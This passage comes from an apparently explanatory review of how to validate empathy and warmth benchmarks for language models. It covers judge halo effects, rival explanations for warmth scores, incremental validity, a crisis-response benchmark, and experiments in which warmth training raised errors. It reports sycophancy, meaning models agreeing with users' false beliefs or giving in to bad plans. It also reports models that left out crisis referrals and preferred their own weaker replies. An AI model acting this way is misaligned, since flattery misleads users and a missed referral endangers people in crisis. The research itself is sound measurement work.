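Here $x_{tm}$ is the score for trait $t$ by method $m$, and the loadings $\lambda_{tm}$ and $\gamma_{tm}$ set how strongly the trait and the method affect it. If the method loadings are larger than the trait loadings, the scores depend more on the method than on the trait. The invented table is too small for the full model, because it has six correlations and the model has ten unknowns (eight loadings, the correlation between the traits and the correlation between the methods). Three traits and three methods give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, which is enough in principle. But 25 AI models are far too few to estimate 24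 unknowns in practice, and the software may return impossible answers such as a negative variance. Psychologists usually want at least a couple of hundred test-takers.

Contreras ran into this limit with 25 models. The five dimensions in his questionnaire stayed almost the same when he split the data, but a strict factor model fit poorly, scoring 0.53 on a common index where 0.95 is a usual standard for good fit. He also tried a simpler test that needs only three scores. If a single attribute explained models' self-descriptions, human ratings and model judges' ratings, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations. For responsiveness, that product was 0.32, but the observed correlation was 0.18. With only 25 models, this shortfall could have been due to chance.

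The *heterotrait-monotrait ratio* asks less of the data. It divides the average correlation between items for different traits by the typical correlation between items for the same trait:

$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{\text{empathy}} \times \bar r_{\text{warmth}}}}$$

Suppose empathy items correlate at 0.60 with one another, warmth items at 0.50 with one another, and empathy items at 0.50 with warmth items. Dividing the correlation between the traits by the geometric mean of the correlations within them gives 0.50/√(0.60 × 0.50), or 0.91. A common rule treats a ratio above 0.85 as a sign that the two traits are not distinct. The ratio can't show why the scores overlap, though. If one judge scores all the items, its scoring habits push the ratio towards 1 even when the traits differ.

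With few models, the builder should publish the plain table of correlations with a confidence interval for each. A second table can correlate the scores of individual replies, after subtracting each model's average from its replies' scores. With thousands of replies, this table shows fairly precisely whether the judge can distinguish an empathetic reply from a warm one, but not whether models differ in empathy.

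### AttuneBench

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) has unusually good data for this kind of analysis. In most empathy benchmarks, outsiders judge invented conversations. Here, 11 American adults had 200 real conversations with language models whose names they didn't know, on topics drawn at random from a list of 50, such as debt, siblings and breakups. They rated their own mood on 20 feelings before and after, and tagged the points at which it shifted.

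Afterwards each participant went through the conversation turn by turn and answered at least ten yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether it asked a follow-up question. They answered each question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have liked. The model then used those preferences to write a second reply, and the participant wrote a third and compared all three.

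Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then went through the same conversations. At each turn, a model drafted its own reply, predicted the participant's mood tags and yes/no answers, and ranked the three replies as it thought the participant would. Mistral Large, one of the 11 models, judged the drafts.

The scores were weakly or negatively correlated with one another. Accuracy at ranking replies correlated −0.097 with accuracy at predicting participants' yes/no preferences across the 2,200 pairs of model and conversation, and −0.36 across the 11 models' averages. The two Claude Opus models were the best at ranking replies and the worst at predicting yes/no preferences. The judged quality of drafts correlated at most 0.248 with any other measure. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in models consists of separable capabilities.

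Noisy measures would also produce low correlations, and noise is clearly the better explanation for one measure, emotion labels. Differences between models accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in emotion-label scores, and ten of the 11 models scored between 0.133 and 0.141. With differences this small, even an average over 200 conversations has a reliability of only about 0.38. The ranking of models on emotion labels is therefore mostly chance, and its failure to match the other rankings is not evidence of separate skills.

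Noise can't explain the result for ranking replies. The choice of model accounted for about 20% of the variation there, so the averages have a reliability of about 0.98. The result also doesn't depend on one person's taste, because an Opus model came first for seven of the 11 participants. But with only 11 models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.36 runs from about −0.79 to 0.31, and removing the two Opus models changes the correlation to 0.17. The evidence better supports an unusual profile for Opus than a general conflict between the two skills.

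The figure of 0.248 also makes the scores look more separate than they are, because it comes from single conversations, where chance strongly affects scores. Across the 11 models' averages, the judged quality of drafts has a rank correlation of 0.56 with accuracy at ranking replies. That correlation is uncertain too, but it gives little reason to think the two are independent.

Campbell and Fiske's table suggests another explanation, that the scores depend on the format of the task. All pairs of individual measures that correlate at 0.60 or more share a format. Two ways of scoring the same rankings correlate at 0.89, and two ways of scoring the same emotion labels correlate at 0.61. The yes/no questions about what a reply did and what the participant wanted cover different things in the same format, and accuracy on them correlates at 0.60. Ranking replies and predicting yes/no preferences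 both test judgment of what the participant wants, but in different formats, and their scores do not agree. This disagreement is at least as much a failure of convergent validity as it is evidence of two skills. Testing every skill in two formats could show which explanation is right.

The formats also test abilities that have little to do with empathy. The participant wrote one of the three replies, so if people usually prefer their own words, a model can do well by recognizing which reply a human wrote. In a small pilot, three people tried to predict the participants' answers for seven conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement with one another was 0.38 to 0.51 for yes/no preferences but only −0.02 to 0.23 for preferred replies. Which reply someone prefers seems to be largely personal, and three of the 11 participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations.

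One unplanned result suggests that format can greatly change a judge's score. On a subset of 25 conversations, the researchers gave each model the participant's psychological profile. Opus 4.7 then ranked replies better than any model in any other condition (0.695), but the judge's score for its drafts fell to 0.506, from 0.833 in the main test. Lubrano's team thinks the judge was reacting to the format of the output. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* warns that the draft scores reflect one model's judgment, and the composite score leaves them out.

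### Halo in a judge's subscales

Many benchmarks have one judge score a reply for empathy, warmth, insight and several other qualities. Human raters have long had trouble judging such qualities independently. E. L. Thorndike, who had proposed social intelligence, reported in 1920 that army officers who thought well of a man rated him highly on nearly everything, including his physique. He called this the halo effect.

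Model judges produce similar patterns. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on a general chat benchmark and found that style, correctness and completeness all loaded mainly on one factor, at about 0.8. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested four other judges on the same benchmark with five criteria. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, but on average the criteria left about 55% of the variation in the judges' overall verdicts unexplained. So the judges barely distinguished the criteria they had been told to use, and much of the variation in their verdicts came from something else or from chance. These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

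Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, began with nine scores for emotionally supportive conversation, such as how specifically a model validates the user's feelings. The first principal component accounted for 71% of the variation, and the most similar pair of scores correlated at 0.90. With nine scores, a 71% share implies an average correlation of about 0.67, almost exactly what Ren's team found among capability benchmarks in areas including mathematics, medicine and common sense. The researchers dropped the two most redundant scores before their main test of 49 models, but the first component still accounted for 67% of the variation in the remaining seven.

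High correlations do not prove halo, since a thoughtful reply may really be good in several ways. Huang's team also found that between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average of all nine scores fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised the advice score by 3.46 points. A subscale that changes independently of the others and responds to a relevant instruction measures something that the others do not.

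*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tries to separate halo from real agreement. It uses a statistical model to remove the quality of the work and the strictness of the judge, then measures how closely a judge's subscores still move together. The planned comparison suggested that 12 model judges marking school essays might show more halo than trained people, but the two groups had marked different essays with different marking guides. When the essays and guides were the same, the difference reversed. On one set of essays, the median for the model judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained raters. The paper treats the question as open. Human ratings can also contain halo, so it is safer to have different people score empathy and warmth in a multitrait-multimethod table.

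A simple remedy is to have the judge score one quality at a time. When Sunkavalli gave each essay criterion its own request, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of six judges improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopts the same practice for the same reason. But Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria separately changed the scores a great deal but not the ranking of models. The two results are compatible because separate requests stop one score from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole reply each time. If it favors a model's style, it can raise that model's score on every criterion.

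Running the same judge again won't reveal this. In Huang and colleagues' data, judges from different companies disagreed about 15 times as much as two runs of one judge. A more direct check is to take a reply to the tenant that contains a mistake about her lease, correct the mistake, and leave every sympathetic word in place. If the warmth score rises, it partly reflects accuracy.

### Five rivals for a warmth score

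Even a judge that distinguishes between its subscales can give warmth points for something other than warmth. Five other explanations for a warmth score are common enough that a benchmark builder should test every score against all of them.

| Rival | How to measure it | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | People read each model's replies and rate its personality on a standard questionnaire | Warmth correlates with agreeableness as highly as with another warmth measure |
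| Sycophancy | Users state something false or propose a bad plan, and raters who don't score warmth record whether the model goes along | The warmest models are also the ones that give in most |
| Answer length | Word count | The ranking changes under a word limit |
| Formatting | Counts of headings, lists, bold type, emojis and exclamation marks | The ranking changes when the tester strips the formatting |
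| Refusal rate | The share of requests that the model declines | The ranking changes when the tester leaves out refusals |

Sycophancy is the hardest trait to separate from warmth, because people seem to hear empathy in it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read chats between a user and a chatbot and describe the chatbot. The researchers reduced 30 candidate statements to eight, covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Across the studies, chatbots rated as more sycophantic also tended to be rated as more empathetic. Part of this link may be a halo effect, since the same person gave both ratings after reading the same chat. Excitement made a good impression, obsequiousness made a bad one, and uncritical agreement had mixed effects. A benchmark should therefore report the three separately, because a total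 score could obscure the fact that a model agrees with everything but never flatters.

Scoring rules can help separate comfort from agreement. *What Users Cannot See* scores soothing and endorsing separately. Its judges first decide whether a behaviour is present, then rate its strength from 1 to 4 and give one sentence of evidence. A reply that tells the tenant this must be a terrible month but questions whether she owes seven months' rent can therefore score high for soothing and low for endorsing.

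A trait score can measure almost nothing but length. In Contreras's data, model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with word count, while human ratings correlated only 0.44. The human raters evidently also counted other things as verbosity, such as unnecessary disclaimers. But the model judges' ratings of responsiveness were only weakly related to length, formatting and exclamation marks, so a benchmark builder has to check each score separately.

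Agreement with human labels doesn't rule out these rival explanations. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested simple rules that ignore the quality the labels are meant to record, and the rules reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections. A judge that matches 67% of such labels may therefore have learned nothing about warmth. The builder should test a similar rule, such as "the longer reply is warmer", and report how much better the judge does.

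Refusals matter because a model that declines a request tends to sound cold and can't sound sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 replies from eight Gemini models to prompts that invited flattery, false agreement or help with wrongdoing. Whether the model had refused or complied explained 29% of the variation in its sycophancy scores, which is too much to ignore but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The same judge scored both refusal and sycophancy, which may have inflated the overlap. The human check was also weak, because the five raters included Keough and three relatives.

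With 25 models, a single regression of the warmth score on all five rivals would be misleading, because five measures unrelated to warmth would explain about 21% of the score's variance by chance (5 divided by 24). Length, formatting and refusal vary from reply to reply, so the builder can test them on thousands of replies and check whether a model's longer replies score as warmer than its own shorter ones. Agreeableness and sycophancy describe how a model behaves across many conversations, so the builder has to compare them with warmth across models, one at a time, and publish the interval around each correlation.

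## Testing whether the score predicts anything that existing measures miss

An empathy score should help someone predict an outcome they care about, such as whether a user in danger gets help, better than they could with the scores they already have. A score that doesn't do this may be useless even if it is distinct from capability, agreeableness, answer length and the judge's taste.

The psychologist Lee Sechrest set this standard in 1963, in *Incremental Validity: A Recommendation*. He argued that a correlation between a clinical test and a patient's later condition was not enough to justify the test. A clinician already has a case history and an interview, so the test should be judged only on what it adds to them.

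### Comparing two predictions

The tester predicts the same outcome twice, first from the existing measures alone and then with the new score added. With capability $C$ as the only existing measure, empathy score $E$ and outcome $Y$, the two predictions are

$$\hat Y_1 = a_0 + a_1 C, \qquad \hat Y_2 = b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 E$$

The increment is the difference between the shares of variation that they explain:

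$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{2} - R^2_{1}$$

Suppose a housing advice service tries 25 models and records how many distressed users each one persuades to call a human adviser. If capability alone explains 25% of the differences between models, and capability and empathy together explain 31%, empathy adds 6 percentage points.

Part of that increment may be chance. When the tester fits both formulas to the same 25 models, adding any score improves the fit. Even a column of random numbers would add about 3.3% on average (the unexplained 75% divided by 23). It is safer to fit the formulas on some of the models and compare their errors on the rest. A useless score then tends to make the second formula's predictions slightly worse.

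### Emotional intelligence at work and at school

Measures of emotional intelligence predict job performance when no other predictors are included. O'Boyle, Humphrey and colleagues (2011), in *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance*, pooled earlier studies and found corrected correlations of 0.24 to 0.30, depending on the type of measure. A year earlier, Joseph and Newman had found 0.47 for the broad questionnaires. In 2020, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues pooled results on academic performance from more than 42,000 students. The table shows how much emotional intelligence still predicted after each team controlled for intelligence and the Big Five.

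| Measure and outcome | Source | Correlation before controls | Variation added after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability tests, job performance | O'Boyle and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.4% |
| Broad questionnaires, job performance | O'Boyle and colleagues | 0.28 | 6.8% |
| Broad questionnaires, job performance | Joseph and Newman | 0.47 | 14.2% |
| Ability tests, academic performance | MacCann and colleagues | 0.24 | 1.7% |
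| Questionnaires on emotional abilities, academic performance | MacCann and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.7% |
| Broad questionnaires, academic performance | MacCann and colleagues | 0.19 | 2.3% |

Joseph and Newman's increment for ability tests was 0.2%, even smaller than O'Boyle's. It rose to 1.5% in jobs with a lot of emotional labour, such as nursing and sales, where workers have to manage the feelings they show. If existing measures explain 25% of the variance in performance, an extra 1.5% raises the correlation between predicted and actual performance from 0.50 to about 0.515. In jobs with little emotional labour, Joseph and Newman found that people with higher ability scores performed slightly worse, so the average across all jobs combines effects in opposite directions.

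Both sides found support in these results. Antonakis concluded that ability tests fail the comparison with intelligence and personality, and that Joseph and Newman's method had even favoured the tests. Their calculation assumed a correlation of 0.47 between intelligence and job performance, whereas he preferred about 0.70. The choice affects how much a test appears to add. Suppose a test of emotional intelligence correlates 0.24 with performance and 0.30 with intelligence. If intelligence correlates 0.47 with performance, the test explains a further 1.1% of the variance in performance beyond intelligence, but at 0.70 it explains only a further 0.1%. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that the usual statistical corrections had inflated such correlations, and put the one between intelligence and job performance at 0.31. The same test would then add 2.4%.

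O'Boyle's team concluded that its results supported emotional intelligence, partly because of a dominance analysis. This method divides the explained variation among the predictors by averaging what each one adds to every possible combination of the others, so a predictor gets credit for information it shares with them. If two tests each correlate 0.40 with performance and 0.90 with each other, dominance analysis assigns each 8.4% of the variation in performance, although adding either test to the other explains only another 0.8%. Dominance analysis helps explain which attributes go with good performance, but an employer who already has one of the tests needs to know how much the other would add.

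Joseph and Newman wrote in a 2015 summary that ability tests add almost nothing to intelligence and personality in predicting overall job performance. They left open whether the tests might predict other things, such as job satisfaction or who emerges as a leader. MacCann's results give some support to this caution, because ability tests improved predictions more at school than at work. Her team suggested that emotional skill helps students cope with anxiety and make friends. They also suggested that subjects such as literature teach some of what the tests measure. If this overlap explains the improvement, the result is weaker evidence for the value of emotional skill.

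The larger puzzle was why the broad questionnaires, which have the weakest claim to measure an intelligence, predicted job performance so well. A later meta-analysis by Grobelny and colleagues (2021) again found the strongest relation for self-report and the weakest for ability tests. Joseph, Newman and O'Boyle had already proposed an explanation, with Jing Jin, in *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* They revised the correlation with supervisors' ratings down from 0.47 to 0.29. When they also controlled for the seven familiar attributes that account for most of the variation in questionnaire scores, including people's ratings of their own performance, the questionnaires' weight in the formula fell to −0.02.

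Controlling for people's ratings of their own performance shows where the questionnaires' predictive power comes from, because the questionnaires contain similar self-ratings. This answers the possible objection that such ratings are too close to the outcome to be a fair control. The 14% was an increment over a short list of other measures, and it disappeared when more were included. An AI benchmark that mixes warmth, insight and good advice could likewise improve predictions a lot when added to an exam score, but not at all when added to a fuller set of measures.

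### False increments from a noisy control

Even a complete list of controls can fail if the controls are measured badly. Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni explained why in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016). For example, ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather. If a researcher controls for temperature using a good thermometer, the link between them disappears. But if the researcher controls for people's ratings of how hot they felt, ice cream sales will still seem to predict drownings, because the sales figures contain information about temperature that the ratings missed.

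An empathy score can get false credit in the same way. Suppose true capability correlates 0.6 with the outcome and 0.8 with the empathy score, and nothing else links the two. The empathy score and the outcome will then correlate 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Nobody can observe true capability, so the tester uses a capability score with a reliability of 0.70. Noise multiplies that score's correlations by √0.70, so it correlates 0.50 with the outcome and 0.67 with empathy. With every measure rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the weight on the empathy score is

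$$b_2 = \frac{r_{YE} - r_{YC}\,r_{EC}}{1 - r_{EC}^2} = \frac{0.48 - 0.336}{1 - 0.448} \approx 0.26$$

and the increment is

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_{YE} - r_{YC}\,r_{EC})^2}{1 - r_{EC}^2} = \frac{0.144^2}{0.552} \approx 0.038$$

The empathy score seems to explain nearly 4% more of the variation, a larger increment than four of the six in the table, although its only useful information is about capability. With a perfect capability score, the increment would be zero, because the numerator would be 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The false increment falls to 0.5% if the capability score has a reliability of 0.90, and rises to 8.5% if the reliability is 0.50.

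Testing more models makes this mistake more likely. A false increment of 4% would usually not be statistically significant with 25 models, but with about 155 it would be significant four times out of five. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the rate of false discoveries could approach 100% in large samples.

The simplest way to avoid a false increment is to average several good capability benchmarks. The tester can also correct the capability score's correlations for unreliability before calculating the weight. In the example, this restores the correlations to 0.6 and 0.8, and the weight becomes zero. But the reliability figure used in the correction has to reflect how well the score measures all the capability that matters for the outcome. If the score comes from a mathematics exam, correcting only for its small run-to-run noise would leave most of the false increment.

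Noise in the empathy score can instead hide a real improvement in prediction. Correcting only the capability score may therefore understate what the benchmark adds, so testers should also report the result with both scores corrected.

### One factor, but better predictions from several

Few benchmark builders have data on real-world outcomes, so they may try to predict one benchmark from others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did this with a public leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks with software tools, measure anything separate from academic knowledge, coding and other skills.

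The data cover 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times. Most configurations lack some economic scores. Only 96, from 89 distinct models, have all 12 scores, and both of Zhu's main tests used those 96.

The structural test for a separate economic factor used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the factors in tables of random numbers the same size as the data. Strength is measured in units of one benchmark's variation. Only the first factor passed, with a strength of 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79. The second had a strength of 0.91 against a threshold of 1.57. The result was the same after Zhu removed each benchmark's trend over time.

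Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and split the configurations into five groups. Using four groups, Zhu summarised the other 11 benchmarks as either a simple average or scores on three factors, then learned to predict the hidden benchmark from each summary. Zhu checked the predictions on the fifth group, which had not been used to find the factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 80.8%, an improvement of 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5). Using only one configuration per model gave almost the same result.

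The tests disagree partly because the structural one is much harder to pass. It requires a second factor to account for about one and a half benchmarks' worth of shared variation, while the prediction test requires a gain of only a few percent. The tests also address different questions. Using three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks too, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. The 12 benchmarks therefore seem to contain more than one dimension, but none specific to economic work.

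Even that conclusion depends on the prediction method. The improvement appeared with two linear methods but reversed with two decision-tree methods. The tree methods were less accurate overall, which is a reason to trust them less on a sample of 96.

Zhu recommends both tests to anyone who builds a new benchmark. They are useful for an empathy benchmark, but neither measures incremental validity in Sechrest's sense, because both treat the new benchmark's score as the outcome to predict. An empathy score that the other benchmarks predict badly still has to be tested against an outside outcome. The finding of one dominant factor also doesn't extend to empathy, because none of the 12 benchmarks measures it.

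The precautions still apply. Testers should keep all settings of one model in the same group, so that they never fit a formula on one setting of a model and test it on another. They should also control for release date, which explained about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. If newer models are both more empathetic and better at satisfying users, an empathy score will seem to predict satisfaction even if developers improved the two separately.

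### What a small sample can show

Wang and colleagues, whose audit showed that always answering "unsafe" earned a high score, also tested whether agent-safety benchmarks predict anything beyond capability. Their main outcome was success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, in which a model exchanges several messages with a simulated customer. Their capability score combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and had a rank correlation of 0.60 with task success.

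After adjusting for capability, they detected no further link between task success and any of three safety benchmarks. The adjusted correlations ran from −0.23 to 0.19. This looks like good evidence that the safety scores are unrelated to usefulness, but the sample was too small to support that conclusion. With 18 models, a true correlation has to be about 0.62 before a study has an 80% chance of detecting it. The approximate rule for $n$ models is

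$$r_{\min} \approx \tanh\!\left(\frac{2.8}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function on most calculators. The minimum is still 0.53 with 25 models, and it takes about 85 models to detect a correlation of 0.30. For comparison, the correlations between emotional intelligence and job performance that started a decades-long argument were mostly below 0.30.

Small samples can also show strong correlations where no real relationship exists. Early in the audit, Wang's team had results from seven models on two safety benchmarks: AgentHarm, which tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks, and R-Judge, scored by how many harmless records a model correctly clears. The correlation between them was −0.64, which would have suggested that models that refuse harmful tasks also tend to flag harmless records. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers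 drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative.

After the adjustment for capability, one correlation stood out. AgentHarm scores correlated 0.72 with how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result mainly shows that two measures of the same behaviour agree. An empathy benchmark can seem to predict something new in the same way if the outcome it predicts is another judge's rating of how caring the replies sound.

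A builder who can't find 85 models can again compare replies from the same model. If 2,000 users each rate whether they felt able to act on the model's advice, the builder can check whether the more empathetic replies get better ratings. Someone choosing between models still needs evidence that models with higher average scores get better results.

### Choosing outcomes for empathy

An outcome used to test an empathy benchmark should matter to the user, come from a different source than the score, and be something the score would predict if the benchmark's claim were true. Conversation length fails the first requirement, since a lonely person may keep talking to a model that makes the loneliness worse. A rating from the same model judge that produced the score fails the second.

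The most obvious outcome to predict is users' wellbeing over time. A researcher would randomly assign people to models and measure their wellbeing before they start, after a week and after a month. A rating taken straight after the conversation would mostly measure relief, which flattery can also provide. The researcher would also have to follow up with people who stopped using the model, because those it helped least may be the first to stop.

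A chatbot is a small part of most people's lives, so detecting its effect on wellbeing requires a large study. Suppose the choice of model accounts for 1% of the variation in wellbeing after a month. Each model would then need about 400 users for their average wellbeing to reach a reliability of 0.80, so comparing 25 models would take about 10,000 people. Large AI companies could easily run a study of that size, but most academic groups could not.

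Accurate beliefs are easier to measure. Before the grieving tenant talks to a model, a researcher can ask her whether she thinks she owes all seven months' rent, then ask again afterwards and a week later. The researcher should count separately how often users keep a correct belief and how often they give up a mistaken one, since a model that agrees with everyone will do well on the first count and badly on the second. Controlling for capability is particularly important here because a model needs to know some housing law to correct a mistake about it. If the empathy score still improves the prediction with that control, one plausible reason is that people accept a correction more readily from a model that has understood their situation.

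For the most serious conversations, the outcome might be whether the model directs someone in danger to human help. These conversations are rarer than those about ordinary distress, but the outcome is much less ambiguous, and a recent benchmark provides detailed evidence on it.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, tested how 25 leading models respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. It used 718 simulated conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. Each conversation has its own list of yes-or-no criteria, 6,901 in all. A language model drafted most of the lists, then clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many more. Three model judges vote on whether a model's final reply meets each criterion, and the model's score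 is the weighted share of criteria met.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. Models were much better at tone than at intervening. The median model met 85.2% of the criteria for compassion and 98.2% for not moralising, but only 70.3% for directing the user to suitable help and 46.0% for calming the situation with practical steps. Several models met more than 85% of the compassion criteria but less than half of the criteria for calming the situation. A crisis service that chose a model by its compassion score alone could therefore get one that is poor at calming a crisis.

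In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it then missed at least one action that the clinician had specified for connecting the user with help. The share was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

The researchers examined 200 of the conversations behind the 35% figure and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. In the other 5.5%, the model offered no route at all, which would amount to roughly 2% of all the recognised crises. More often, the model gave general advice when the clinician wanted a specific service or safety step, or it had mentioned help earlier and left it out of the final reply. A 2% rate of complete failure is still alarming for a product with millions of users, but it is far below the 35% that a reader might assume.

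The failures also seem to come more from propensity than ability. For each criterion a model had missed, the researchers showed the model its own reply and one that met the criterion. The model could nearly always identify the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but usually preferred its own when asked only which message was better. Such cases accounted for 85% of the points lost. A multiple-choice test of crisis support would probably have missed the problem.

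The models may sometimes have been right. When they explained their preference, they often defended leaving out a referral, and Rein and colleagues accept that their study can't settle which judgment is clinically better. The score also doesn't clearly match clinicians' overall opinion of a reply. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, while the others met 58.2%, but the clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send. Because the conversations are simulated, nobody knows whether a higher score would lead more people to call for help.

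DistressBench's referral score could still serve as an outcome for testing other empathy benchmarks, because a missed referral is a more concrete failure than a cold tone. The tester would predict each model's referral score from capability, then check whether adding an empathy score from a different benchmark with a different judge improves the prediction. Using DistressBench's own compassion score would be a mistake, because the same three judges award both scores, which could make them correlate even if compassion and referrals were unrelated.

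The controls must also include reply length. Among replies to the same conversation, longer ones tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.40 for compassion and 0.19 for referral. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, more than twice as many as the typical model, and fell from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. They think this adjustment corrects too much, because naming a crisis line and setting out a safety plan takes words. The tester should therefore report the increment with and without length in the formula, and have clinicians check whether the extra words contain help the user could act on.

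## Changing warmth on purpose and seeing what else changes

Rehani and colleagues had people rate chatbots and found that perceived sycophancy correlated 0.32 with perceived empathy and 0.47 with agreeableness. Warmth might make a model give in more easily, people might interpret agreement as empathy, or developers might train for both qualities at once. Correlations across more chatbots would not distinguish these explanations, but an experiment can. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can copy the model, make one copy warmer and see which other scores change.

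### Validity as cause and effect

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argued that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better. But teaching a child to read does not change her shoe size, so shoe size does not measure reading ability, even if the two are highly correlated.

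In 2012 Maul applied this kind of standard to the MSCEIT. He argued that nobody had examined the whole chain of reasoning from differences in emotional ability to differences in scores, and he found reasons for concern at every step. For instance, a large vocabulary may also raise the score. The test's developers replied in *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012) that the scoring methods stood up to scrutiny and that many published reliabilities were probably too low. They also collected evidence on how the MSCEIT relates to other tests, which is useful but doesn't explain why people's scores differ.

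Psychologists can try to change the attribute itself by teaching emotional skills to one group and comparing it with an untaught group. If the taught group then scores higher, the course may have improved emotional ability, but it also taught vocabulary and the textbook view of which reactions are healthy. Nobody can hold a person's intelligence exactly fixed during the course, or observe the same person both with and without the course. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden add in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that an attribute that explains differences between people need not describe any process inside one person. With a language model, a tester can at least compare the same model with and without the change.

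### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, ran this experiment on five models: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping the content, then trained each model on the rewritten conversations. Human raters judged the trained models' replies to be warmer.

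The original and warm versions then answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers also added remarks to the questions, saying, for example, that the user felt down or believed a wrong answer.

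| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference or admiration towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average in its main analysis. The effect on sycophancy is also smaller than 11.0 points. Warm models in that analysis made 6.8 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so only about 4 points are specific to false beliefs.

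On MMLU and a test of school mathematics, the warm versions did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. This is good evidence that warmth is distinct from general capability, since the researchers raised warmth and left capability nearly unchanged. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The training changed more than warmth, though. The rewriting instructions in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) called for empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the informal style of a trusted friend. A model that learns to validate feelings may start to validate beliefs too. The experiment can't show which of these changes caused the errors.

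### The missing neutral control

Any further training can damage a model, whatever the tone of the training data. To check for this, Ibrahim's team trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were always lower than the warm versions'. The researchers concluded that warmth probably caused the warm versions' extra errors.

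A cold control can't fully support that conclusion, because coldness may have its own effect on accuracy. Suppose that training on these conversations lowers accuracy by 4 points, a warm tone lowers it by 3 more, and a cold tone raises it by 4. The warm model will be 7 points less accurate than the original, and the cold model will be just as accurate as the original. It will look as if the training did no harm and warmth caused the whole 7-point drop, when warmth caused only 3 points of it.

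In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison by training three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with the replies either left unaltered or made warmer. Training on the unaltered replies often hurt performance as much as training on the warm ones. The DeepSeek model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 82% to 55% with the unaltered replies and to 59% with the warm ones. On the four benchmarks that both teams used, models trained on warm replies scored about 2 points higher on average than those trained on unaltered replies, mostly because of DeepSeek.

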